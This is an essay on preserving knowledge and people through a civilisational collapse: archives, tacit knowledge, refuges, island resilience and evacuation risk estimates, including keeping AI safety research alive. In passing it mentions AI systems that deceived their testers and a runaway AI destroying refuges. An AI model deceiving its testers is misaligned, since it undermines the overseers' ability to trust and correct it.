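Phones are a good complement to a vault. In *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, a forum thread, one commenter mentions using the offline app Kiwix to carry the full English Wikipedia with images, which takes up 86 gigabytes, on a phone. Another suggests burying old phones loaded with useful collections, along with solar or hand-crank chargers. Someone else replies that digital storage is a poor choice for information that has to last centuries, but that memory sticks in safe, prominent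 places would still be a good first step.

The GitHub Arctic Code Vault stores 188 reels of film in a disused coal mine in the Norwegian Arctic. The reels hold every public GitHub project that was active on 2 February 2020, the work of nearly four million programmers. GitHub (2020) put the code at 21 terabytes. The film stores it as tiny QR codes, so survivors would need a scanner, a computer and the ability to decode it.

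GitHub has tried to help readers who have never seen a computer. Each reel carries a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish that people can read without decoding anything. In 2022 the company added a "Tech Tree", a mostly human-readable selection of works on software, computers and the technologies behind them. The vault also holds Wikipedia's text in the same five languages.

GitHub worries less about the film decaying than about whether anyone will know or care enough to keep it. On the advice of the Long Now Foundation, it put the reels in an engraved steel vault weighing 1,400 kilograms, so that people who don't know what it is will still see that it is extraordinary. It also placed a smaller selection in libraries on three continents. GitHub admits that the vault's value may turn out to be mostly historical, which seems right for the code itself. Few survivors rebuilding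 a water supply could use the projects of four million programmers, and a society able to reach a mine in the high Arctic and decode the film would probably have recovered a good deal already.

### What to store

In his 1998 essay *A Book For All Seasons*, the scientist James Lovelock argued that the world needed one clear book instead of a complete archive. He compared civilisation to a social insect's nest. The insects' genes carry the instructions for building the nest, but people have no permanent, widespread record from which to rebuild civilisation, and hardly anyone who works in the electricity industry could make a wire or a switch.

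Lovelock proposed a primer on science that any intelligent person could understand. It would explain how to light a fire, how blood circulates, what bacteria do, and how to measure temperature and pressure. It had to be on durable paper, because survivors might not have the machines to read electronic media. Monks looked after books in the Dark Ages, but science has few institutions like monasteries, so he thought the primer should be good enough to earn a place in every home, school and place of worship. Survivors could then find a copy even if no institution had looked after it.

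No such book has spread that widely. Science Friday's *How To Survive The Anthropocene* describes *The Earth and I*, published eighteen years after the essay, as a version of Lovelock's guide. The book is a collection of essays meant to help people understand the Earth better, a more modest aim than restoring science from scratch.

Dartnell's *The Knowledge* is closer to what Lovelock had in mind. Dartnell thinks ordinary libraries have the wrong structure for survivors, because their books explain how people do things now. A book on solar panels, for example, is written for people who can already get silicon about as pure as that in computer chips. Someone starting with nothing needs manageable steps, such as using mirrors to concentrate sunlight, boil water and drive a steam engine. Manuals of this kind are sometimes called "bootstrapping" manuals, because each step provides the means for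 the next. Dartnell would also include several starting points, so that people who still have working lathes don't have to begin with charcoal.

Sometimes a single idea is enough for survivors to skip centuries of trial and error. Germ theory is one example. People who know that invisible living things cause disease can boil their water straight away, and if they doubt the theory, they can make a lens to see the germs for themselves.

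His book has only 300 pages, though, and he wrote it for readers in bookshops. He says he made some things seem easier than they are. Mathematics gets a single footnote, mainly because he thought it would be hard to make interesting. He drafted a ten-step guide to founding a democracy but threw it away because he decided that whoever had the biggest gun would make those decisions.

A serious version could draw on the large literature on "appropriate technology", meaning equipment that people can make and mend locally. One company designed an incubator for premature babies entirely from common car parts, so that any mechanic could repair it. Dartnell downloaded about 10 gigabytes of this material for his research and found 80% of it useless and about 5% "absolute gold dust". A complete archive would include all of it, and survivors would have far less time than Dartnell to find the useful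 material.

The Long Now Foundation has been building a bigger collection, the Manual for Civilization, at its base in San Francisco. The foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* sets a goal of 3,500 books, of which 1,007 were on the shelves when it appeared. Only one of the four categories covers practical skills such as midwifery, navigation and forging tools. The others are long-term thinking, science fiction and the cultural canon. The foundation says it wants to start a conversation about civilisation and isn't predicting a collapse. The collection's location in a large American city is an obvious weakness for a recovery archive, although the foundation plans to scan the books and put them online.

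Choosing books also raises the question of whose civilisation people would restart. When the foundation's co-founder Stewart Brand picked 76 titles, the writer Maria Popova pointed out that women had written only one of them, co-written another and edited a third. The foundation asked Popova for her own list, and she found that no list of thirty books could represent everyone.

Other proposals put more weight on making sure survivors find the knowledge. The restart-manual thread suggests sending paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and ten important books to 100 places whose chances of surviving are fairly independent, including sites in New Zealand, an Antarctic research base and nuclear submarines. *Civilization Recovery Kits*, a forum post about a catastrophe that leaves 10,000 to 100,000 people alive, suggests putting boxes in libraries, museums and stations, where people are likely to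 look. Each box would contain a paper Wikipedia, a laptop, a hand-cranked generator, a radio and a map showing the other kits. The post suggests preventing early looting with a lock that stays shut as long as there is mains electricity. It calls this idea naive, and the lock would also open in an ordinary power cut.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Some of what an engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice. Its importance for archives depends on how far a competent reader can get with written instructions alone. The sociologist Harry Collins studied almost exactly this question in *The TEA Set* (1974).

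In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. The parts cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

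Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked with one. Even with this help, first attempts often failed. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, couldn't make it work and gave up.

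Part of the problem was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One of them realised only from experience that a rival's success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that everyone had considered insignificant. Other details mattered less than the experts suggested. The source laboratory for one design gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two others built lasers that worked perfectly well, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other, an American laboratory, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

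This study probably overstates the problem for a good recovery manual in one respect, because many of the scientists were competing, whereas a manual's authors would want readers to succeed. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always included enough to show that the work had succeeded but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Collins noted that a later article gave unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory still began by telephoning its authors. He also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

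In other respects the study understates the problem. Its readers were professional physicists with well-equipped laboratories, and they could phone an expert when they got stuck, which survivors opening an archive after a century could not do.

Nuclear weapons are a much larger example. According to The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing an atomic bomb would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the weapons' history and their designers' recollections to argue that much of the knowledge needed to build them is held by people. They argue that if design stopped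 and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, and building them again would be partly reinvention rather than just copying.

Reinventing something with good notes is still easier than inventing it, but written instructions are more likely to work for some jobs than for others. Boiling water takes no special skill. Building a crude windmill generator takes some, but the builder can see whether it works and try again. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure and temperature. This requires strong steel vessels, pumps and a catalyst, and a bad weld could kill the people learning the process. For the first few generations, a page on manure and crop rotation would probably help survivors grow more food than a complete account of the factory process would.

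Collins's findings also suggest that a manual should say how rough a part can be and still work, what each fault looks like, and which steps its writers have seen beginners get wrong. A kit could include a working generator to take apart, which may teach more than a diagram. Some skills are best preserved by keeping people trained in them. One contributor to the restart-manual thread proposes placing equipment and training for important technologies in New Zealand, which imports much of its technology, because restarting from Wikipedia could be very slow.

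### Recovery drills

The easiest way to test instructions is to give them to people who have never done the job. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, said it was especially keen to pay for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people try to rebuild key industrial technology using only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. The fund closed later that year, after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it, went bankrupt.

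Dartnell has tried several times to get a television series made in which engineers and scientists spend a year on a desert island with basic tools and see how far they get. He also recognises that no drill could reproduce a real recovery, which would involve a society of thousands or tens of thousands of people and take years or generations. A drill also couldn't reproduce the hunger and fear that would come with it.

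Small drills could still test individual instructions, as Denkenberger and colleagues proposed for hand tools and safe water. For the generator, a funder could give ten groups the plans and access to a scrapyard, with no internet and nobody to ask. If all ten succeed, the true success rate for similar groups is probably above 74%, because at any lower rate, the chance of all ten succeeding would be less than 5%. If all ten fail, the rate is probably below 26%. Either result would be a great improvement on the 30% guess used above. Failures would also show which steps were missing from the plans.

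A more ambitious proposal is to bury 10,000 caches of machinery around the world, each perhaps a shipping container with a wind turbine, an engine, a tractor and instructions. Its proposer would first test prototypes with people of different skill levels and improve the design until at least one in ten simulated recoveries succeeded. No existing archive appears to have met even this low target.

### Would ordinary libraries be enough?

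A sceptic can reply that the world already has a huge number of archives, including the libraries in dry countries that Rodriguez expects to survive a nuclear war. A commenter on *Civilization Recovery Kits* says that many archives already have disaster plans, and that institutions like the Smithsonian and the British Library keep a lot of material in vaults. The commenter also warns that preserving paper for a long time takes specialist skill, so an amateur kit may not last as well as a professional collection. Dartnell accepts that survivors could also copy a good deal from an abandoned car.

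Lovelock thought the books on most shelves would be little help to survivors. He imagined one facing a cholera epidemic with only a book on aromatherapy. That may be true of a bookshop, but a university library would be much more useful. Dartnell's argument that libraries don't lead a reader from simple technologies to advanced ones is more convincing. It supports writing a better guide and adding it to existing libraries, which is far cheaper than building new vaults. If printing and postage came to $20 a copy, supplying 10,000 libraries would cost $200,000.

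The earlier recovery estimates give a rough idea of how much an archive could help. Rodriguez thought surviving knowledge would speed up recovery by a factor of 1.1 to 2. Suppose ordinary books alone would give a factor of 1.1, and a good archive would raise it to 2. In the favourable case, the average wait for industry falls from 3,300 years to 1,800, and the chance that natural extinction comes first falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. In the slowest case, the wait falls from 165,000 years to about 91,000, and the chance falls from 16% to 9.4%. With the same weights as before, 85% and 10%, the archive lowers *u* by about 0.8 percentage points, mostly because of the slowest case.

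This is what an archive could do if it worked and survivors had no adequate substitute. If it meets the four conditions as rarely as the generator plans do, and ordinary books would have been good enough in four cases out of five, the expected fall in *u* is only 0.017 percentage points. With *c* at 5%, the archive lowers the chance of a permanent collapse by about 1 in 117,000.

That may still be worth something. In the model by Denkenberger and colleagues, about $4 million of AI safety research reduces existential risk by the same amount. If safety research is ten times as effective as they assumed, the figure is about $400,000. Putting a well-tested manual in 10,000 libraries could cost less than either figure, though a staffed underground vault probably wouldn't. The calculation also leaves out the people who live during the recovery. Knowing about germs a few centuries sooner would save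 many of them, whatever happened in the long term.

### Dangerous knowledge

An archive could also do harm. A contributor to the restart-manual thread argues that people are more likely than nature to cause a collapse, and that they would do so with technology. Preserving an unbiased sample of today's knowledge might then lead the next civilisation into the same kind of catastrophe, and a very durable archive might do the same to every later one.

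If MacAskill's idea of a rerun is right, an archive that helps survivors recover could still do the long-term future more harm than good by making the rerun slightly more dangerous. With *u* at 5% and the existential risk of the rerun, *p₂*, at 10%, an archive that lowers *u* by 0.8 points does net harm if it raises *p₂* above roughly 10.75%. By the same arithmetic, a manual that also made the rerun slightly safer could be worth twice as much.

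The contributor proposes choosing which knowledge to store. An archive might cover thorium reactors but not uranium ones, or leave out literature that glorifies war. Dartnell considered omitting gunpowder from *The Knowledge* but kept it because, although people can use it in muskets, they also need it for mining, quarrying and digging canals. He thinks a real recovery handbook should leave nothing out, and that the society using it should decide which technologies to adopt, as people do now.

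Including everything in an archive seems too permissive, since the design of a dangerous virus, for example, wouldn't help people grow food. Most knowledge is harder to classify. The chemistry of nitrogen is used to make both fertiliser and explosives, and someone who knows how diseases spread could stop an epidemic or start one. Leaving information out also works only if people can't find it elsewhere. If ordinary libraries survive, a special archive adds little help and little danger, so the objection that archives are redundant weakens the objection that they are dangerous. If the libraries don't survive, the people who compile the archive have far more control over what survivors learn, and far more responsibility for getting it right.

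The need for tacit knowledge provides some protection. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a document about nuclear weapons wouldn't be enough for someone to build a weapon quickly. This reduces the danger most for the technologies that are hardest to build, which include many of the most harmful.

Choosing a cutoff date may be easier than judging each topic. Another commenter on *Civilization Recovery Kits* thinks knowledge of technology from after about 1950 would be mostly useless to so few survivors for many generations, except for making use of scavenged equipment. A manual that ended before then would lose little, and could cover farming, medicine, sanitation, metalworking and basic electricity with almost nothing about engineered diseases or computing. The cutoff wouldn't exclude nuclear weapons, so its writers would still have to decide whether to cover them. Whether an archive should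 include AI safety research is a separate question, because that work is useful only to people close to building advanced AI.

Lovelock expected survivors to want to know what went wrong and why. A plain history of the collapse and the decisions that led to it would be easy to add, though somebody would have to write it after the event. Accounts of past near misses could be added now. One commenter thinks healthcare, farming and education should come first, because for generations people will mainly need to have children, feed them, teach them and keep everyone alive.

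A manual might also give its finders power over everyone else. A contributor to the restart-manual thread imagines one group reaching the industrial age within decades while its neighbours still use stone tools, and suggests locking each stage of the manual behind a test of the readers' values. This probably wouldn't work, since ruthless people can learn to give the approved answers, and the manual would be useless if nobody could open the lock. Spreading copies widely is a simpler precaution. If 100 communities have the same manual, none of them has a monopoly, and the knowledge is much more likely to survive.

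## Should researchers plan for their own survival and that of their work?

Survivors could use a manual on clean water within days of a collapse, but they would have no use for AI safety research until somebody was close to building advanced AI, perhaps centuries later. Few people know the subject well enough to preserve it until then. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a 2022 forum post, gives the fullest plan for doing so and proposes archives and havens for the field.

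The post's author wanted to build the archive by sending "alignment backup kits" to people around the world, with small grants for storing them safely. A basic kit would hold only research from before the collapse, while an advanced kit would let people keep recording new work long after it. EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, was already collecting safety research to train language models, and the author planned to store the same collection.

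The havens would be largely self-sufficient settlements where researchers could keep working. Somebody would have to buy the land and move some residents in before any catastrophe. The residents would need to farm or fish well enough that some of them could do research, and they would need firm rules about who could join, so that newcomers didn't make the whole group fail. Organisers would also list the researchers to evacuate first, give them directions and ideally find someone to drive them. At moments of extreme danger, the researchers would leave early and, with luck, return home afterwards.

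The author thought people not already in research careers should do this planning, and offered them advice and some seed money. That makes sense given comparative advantage, since buying farmland takes no knowledge of machine learning. Choosing what to archive does take that knowledge, but a researcher could do it in a few weeks.

There appears to be no public record of anyone sending out the kits or opening a haven. This is only weak evidence that no haven opened, because the author warned that there would probably be no public updates even if the work went well. A few people have made small archives themselves. One commenter on the post had printed several copies of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a book of essays popular in the field, in the hope that some would survive a catastrophe. A reader of MacAskill's draft on reruns had made a related downloadable archive, but hadn't updated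 it for a couple of years.

### Would the research survive anyway?

MacAskill thinks most of this knowledge would disappear unless people deliberately preserved it. Millions of people can farm, so some farmers would survive almost any collapse, but very few people do safety research. If a field had 500 researchers and a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, about five would be left, probably far apart and busy finding food. Much of what they knew would be tacit, such as which training methods worked in practice and how to interpret a system's odd behaviour.

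Even if all 500 researchers survived, they would be dead long before most of the recoveries that Rodriguez considers possible. They could train successors, but nobody can practise interpreting an AI system's behaviour without an AI system. Any of their work that outlasted a long collapse would therefore mostly be written research.

Some readers of MacAskill's draft doubted that the loss would matter much. One suggested that people who can build advanced AI again may well rediscover how to make it safe, because many safety methods closely resemble the methods used to make AI capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs, both to improve a model's skills and to make it follow instructions. This is a good reason not to fill an archive with training methods. The argument is weaker for dangers that appear only in very capable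 systems, because a rebuilt civilisation might discover those dangers too late.

The reader who thought the key ideas behind AI would fit in a small book also expected hard drives and ordinary books to last through a recovery of less than a century. The key ideas in AI safety may be just as compact, but if civilisation collapsed before AGI, nobody would know which ideas they were. An archive made today couldn't contain a proven way to make AGI safe, because nobody has found one.

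Developing AI again after a collapse could be especially dangerous if knowledge of how to build it survived better than knowledge of how to make it safe. An archive should therefore concentrate on what a rebuilt civilisation is least likely to learn for itself in time, such as reports of systems that deceived their testers, accounts of methods that looked promising but failed, and a plain history of how competition affected developers' decisions. The history might be the most useful part, since a government can act on it without understanding the mathematics.

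### What a printed collection would cost

Suppose an editor chooses 200 papers and essays of 25 pages each, or 5,000 pages. If durable paper, printing and binding cost 10 cents a page, each copy costs $500. A hundred copies cost $50,000, and paying each copy's keeper $500 for postage and storage costs another $50,000. Four months of the editor's time, at $150,000 a year, adds $50,000, for a total of $150,000. These prices are guesses, but they are probably about the right size.

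Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that a safety researcher costs $6 million over a career, or $150,000 a year if the career lasts 40 years. The archive would therefore cost about as much as one researcher for a year. Ten copies of an unedited collection would cost $10,000, which is less than a researcher costs for a month.

In their model, $150,000 of safety research lowers existential risk by about 3 in 10 million. If *c* and *u* are both 5%, the archive does as much good as that research if it lowers the risk of the rerun by about 6 in a million on average. If only one rebuilt civilisation in a hundred found the archive in time and used it, the archive would have to lower the risk in that one case by about 0.06 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.94%. If safety research is ten times as effective as in the model, the reduction would have to be 0.6 points.

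A good collection could plausibly achieve the smaller cut and might achieve the larger one. But much of today's research tests particular systems and will mean little to people who build different ones. A reader of MacAskill's draft proposed recording each year's most important safety papers, which would make an archive easier to update and might help the field in normal times too.

### When does a refuge change the outcome?

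A commenter on the 2022 post thought that keeping experts alive might matter as much as archiving their work, because newcomers may not be able to learn the intuitions that researchers have developed over years. This is the main argument for refuges, and it holds only if a refuge can do something that survivors elsewhere can't.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not have managed alone. He reviewed the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found few that meet the last two conditions.

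| Catastrophe | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|
| Runaway AI | Little, because the AI could destroy the refuge too |
| Earthquake or hurricane | Little, because enough people and resources survive elsewhere |
| Lasting damage to the climate | Little, because the people inside have to come out into the same climate |
| Pandemic engineered to kill everyone | Possibly the only survivors used to modern science and industry |
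| Global food crisis | A secret or well-defended food store |
| Social collapse | A group that already has food, tools and skills in one place |

The strongest case for a refuge is an engineered pandemic. Even then, Beckstead doubts that the people in the refuge would be the only survivors, because more than 100 peoples live largely cut off from the rest of the world and it would be hard for a disease to reach them all. But if industrial society depends on unusual habits of science and business, as some historians think, people in a refuge who have those habits might be more likely than other survivors to rebuild it.

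No refuge could store enough food to noticeably increase the world's supply in a food crisis. A refuge's food would matter only if survivors elsewhere fought over their own food or shared it so widely that they all starved. An armed group could also survive by seizing some grain elevators, though it would be a less desirable group to start a new civilisation.

The world also has many refuges that nobody built for this purpose. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. Beckstead guesses that money would do more if spent on ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear risk, or on better ways to produce food in a crisis.

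The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), he extrapolates from deaths in past wars, where very large wars are rare but less rare than one might expect, to wars that kill nearly everyone. He also assumes that people vary a lot in how well they withstand disasters. The chance that fewer than *s* people survive is then proportional to *s*^0.41. If humanity needs 100 survivors living close together, a refuge that made 50 enough could multiply the chance of extinction by 0.5^0.41, or about 0.75, which is a cut of about a quarter.

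The disaster that Hanson's refuge is meant for is very unlikely, though. In his example, the probability that a catastrophe leaves fewer than 100 people alive is 1 in 500,000 a year, or 1 in 50,000 over ten years. The foundation with $10 million puts the chance of a collapse over ten years at about 1 in 20. Hanson's disaster is much worse than nearly all the collapses that a funder needs to plan for, and far worse than any war on record.

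Hanson would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools. He thinks that 100 survivors would have to start with hunting and gathering, that their machines would soon break, and that most books would be of little practical use. He also says it hardly matters, on a cosmic scale, whether recovery takes 1,000 years or 100,000. By these standards, a machine-learning researcher would be one of the least useful people to admit.

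*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* is more favourable to refuges than Beckstead is, and it covers their engineering. It describes refuges that don't depend on the surface, including underground ones that would make food chemically and shed waste heat through pipes near running groundwater or in ice. Such a refuge could survive more kinds of catastrophe than a remote farm, but would be much harder to build and run.

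### Could a haven keep research going?

A haven for AI safety has a harder task than an ordinary refuge, because its residents have to produce research as well as survive. If one farm worker can feed five other people, as Rodriguez estimates for a farm with good tools, 17 workers could feed a settlement of 100. The others would include children and people who build, teach, nurse and keep watch, so perhaps ten could do research.

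Ten researchers working for a century, with successors replacing those who die, would provide 1,000 researcher-years. With *c* at 5%, that is 50 years in expectation. If the haven succeeds half the time, and its researchers are a fifth as productive without modern computers, the expected total falls to five years. At $150,000 a year, that is worth $750,000, or $7,500 for each of the 100 residents, which wouldn't buy much land, housing and equipment. A year of research might be worth more when hardly anyone else is doing any. Even at three times the value, the haven would have to cost less than $2.25 million to be worth building, and its findings would still have to reach whoever eventually builds AGI.

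A haven for research is useful only in a fairly narrow range of catastrophes. Universities in some countries might still be working after a mild collapse, and everybody in the haven might have to farm after a very severe one.

### Islands as ready-made refuges

An island country already has farms, hospitals and universities, and people pay for them whether or not a catastrophe happens. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson looked for islands that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. Their preliminary results, which they later revised slightly, found only five among 38 island nations: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia would have enough food left over for tens of millions more people.

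Food isn't enough to keep an industrial society going. New Zealand imports all of its diesel and other refined fuel, has closed its only oil refinery, and moves almost all of its food by road. It also imports many of its spare parts, chemicals and electronics, and some of the experts who repair its machinery. If trade stopped, Boyd and Wilson think the country could decline to something like 18th-century farming. Their list of the supplies it would lack is a strong reply to Ord, who wrote in *The precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through with most of its technology and institutions intact.

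Suggested ways to make the country more resilient include running farm machinery on biodiesel or electricity, stockpiling critical components and planning in advance how to ration fuel. Many of these measures would also be useful in normal times. In a comment, Boyd said that the world should have at least two prepared islands, in different hemispheres, because one might become a target.

Islands also have an advantage in a pandemic, since they can close their borders. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, note that islands did relatively well against COVID-19, although even the best candidate refuges have weaknesses. Evacuating to a refuge at the last minute would be risky, because one infected passenger could bring the disease.

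*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of safe places. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on disasters including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, and found no country that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it depends on trade and international cooperation. They inferred some of their results from general features of countries and don't offer the findings as a definitive ranking.

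For the safety field, this suggests a cheaper plan than a secret settlement. A funder who was going to hire five researchers anyway could hire them at an Australian university. They would do useful work even if no catastrophe happened, and in many collapses they would have a better chance of surviving than colleagues in London or San Francisco. However, they would work further from the main laboratories, which could matter a lot if AGI is only a few years away.

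### Who gets a place?

One commenter on the 2022 post warned that the plan resembles a familiar film plot, in which a privileged few escape in an ark while everyone else dies. In *Don't Look Up*, the heroes refuse a place on the president's escape ship, which the audience is meant to admire. The commenter feared that press coverage of a haven would make the field look like a cult, put off talented people and discourage outsiders from cooperating. The author hoped most people would see the difference between rich people saving themselves and researchers trying to protect everyone's future.

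At a *c* of 5%, the field has a 95% chance of reaching AGI without a collapse, and it needs the public's trust throughout that time. If bad publicity reduced the output of a field of 500 researchers by 1% for one year, the field would lose five years of one person's work. That would cancel everything the haven in the example could be expected to produce. Someone else replied that most of the critics would be dead after a catastrophe, but this is callous and ignores the much likelier case in which there is no collapse.

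Choosing evacuees also raises a problem of fairness. The author considered ranking researchers by a proposed online reputation score and called it unbiased. The score would probably favour people who often write in public, and it would ignore whether they can grow food or would leave their families behind. If 20 researchers each brought a partner and two children, they would fill 80 of the 100 places.

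Researchers also have a conflict of interest when they advise donors to build havens for researchers, because they are asking for protection that the donors' other beneficiaries won't get. They may be right that their survival matters more than most people's to the long-term future, but they are badly placed to judge it. A plan run by outsiders, with places for local people and a published method of selection, would be easier to justify. But it would be harder to keep secret, and Hanson thinks a refuge may need isolation, defences or secrecy to survive looters. The archive avoids these problems because storing printed books doesn't deprive anyone of a place in a refuge.

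### Leaving the city

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people working on global risks began asking whether they should leave big cities. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, combined forecasts from eight people to estimate the risk of staying in London for a month.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO use nuclear weapons against each other within the month | 0.067% |
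| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% |
| If so, a well-informed person has failed to leave in time | 25% |
| If so, the explosion kills that person | 78% |

Multiplying these gives a chance of death of about 24 in a million, or 24 micromorts. The range was 7 to 61 micromorts without the highest and lowest forecasts. Someone with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours, so a risk of 24 micromorts shortens her life by about 10 hours on average. Samotsvety advised people not to evacuate, because of the lost work and the trouble of moving.

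If moving out and back takes a researcher two working days, and she gets a fifth less done while she is away, she would lose about 50 hours of work by leaving for one month and gain 10 hours of life. Over two months, she would lose about 85 hours of work.

Her own survival also matters to her research, but only slightly. If she has 35 years of work left at 1,800 hours a year, a risk of 24 micromorts means an expected loss of about an hour and a half of her work. If AGI will arrive in six years and only her work before then counts, the expected loss is about a quarter of an hour. Having a family is a better reason to leave. If four people with 50 years left each stayed, their combined expected loss would be about 42 hours of life, which is close to the working time one person would lose by leaving.

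In October, when the danger seemed greater, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% in the next month and 16% in the next year. The group guessed that readers who stayed in London for one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours by doing so, and recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

The forecasters' numbers show why that event would change the decision so much. They gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within a month of the first use and, if it did, a 14% chance that London would be hit within another month. The table combines these with the last two steps of the March estimate.

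| Situation | Risk of death from staying | Life lost | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 24 micromorts | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| October 2022, before any nuclear use | 37 micromorts | 16 hours | 2.4 hours |
| After nuclear use in Ukraine | 705 micromorts | 310 hours | 44 hours |

After a nuclear attack in Ukraine, our researcher should leave for two months, because she would gain 310 hours of life and lose 85 hours of work. If she cared only about her research output, she would stay, since leaving would save just 44 hours of future work, but few people should value their own lives only for the work they produce.

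These numbers vary widely depending on who makes the estimate and how. When Samotsvety asked its forecasters directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October, their combined answer was 0.066%, more than three times the 0.02% from multiplying the probabilities of each step. At the higher figure, staying for that month meant an expected loss of about 56 hours of life, slightly more than the 50 hours of work lost by leaving. Individual forecasts that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. A nuclear expert who reviewed the March estimate estimated a risk about ten times as high, mostly because he was less confident that people could get out in time and combined earlier estimates differently. Within weeks, the group noted that its October figures seemed a bit out of date.

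With so much uncertainty, it makes more sense to decide in advance what would trigger an evacuation than to recalculate the risk repeatedly. False alarms add up across a field. If 100 researchers each lost 50 hours of work to an unnecessary evacuation, the field would lose nearly three years of one person's work. People who can work just as well from a relative's house in the country can use a more sensitive trigger.

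### Preparing at home

Preparing at home takes much less time. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, argues that home preparations help in "messy middle" scenarios, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or a cyberattack on essential services, but are pointless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if life goes on as normal.

Norman recommends keeping enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks, and a reusable respirator, which costs roughly £20 to £40 and works only if it fits and the wearer has learned to check the seal. To protect against fraud and hacking, he suggests unique passwords, two-factor authentication and an agreement with family to check any urgent request for money through another channel before sending it. He would spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on this, then go back to trying to prevent the disasters.

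Leaving aside the money, a 40-hour week of preparation is worthwhile for someone with 50 years left to live if it lowers their risk of death by about 91 micromorts, or 1 in 11,000. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%. At that risk, the preparations would have to prevent only about one in 110 of those deaths. Even if the true risk is a tenth as high, preventing one in 11 would be enough, and a respirator could plausibly achieve that in a severe pandemic. Supplies for several months would take more money and space for a smaller extra benefit.

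*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* gives a different reason to prepare. It reports that people didn't take warnings about AI seriously because the person giving them seemed to live as if nothing was wrong. Learning to manage without electricity or supply chains would show that the fear was sincere. It also notes that this could backfire, since many people associate survivalists with conspiracy theories.

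A commenter replied that AGI would probably either not be very dangerous or be deadly regardless of what anyone had stored, and that if it brought down civilisation slowly, there would be time to prepare later. That is a fair objection to storing supplies because of AGI itself, but a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could come with little warning and long before AGI. As a sign of worry, a few weeks of tinned food is unlikely to persuade anyone. Changing careers to work on the problem is more convincing, and it also does something about the danger.

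Norman also advises keeping at least one offline backup of important documents. A safety researcher could copy her field's core papers onto the same disk in an afternoon. The disk might not outlast her, but it would give her something to print from if she survived.
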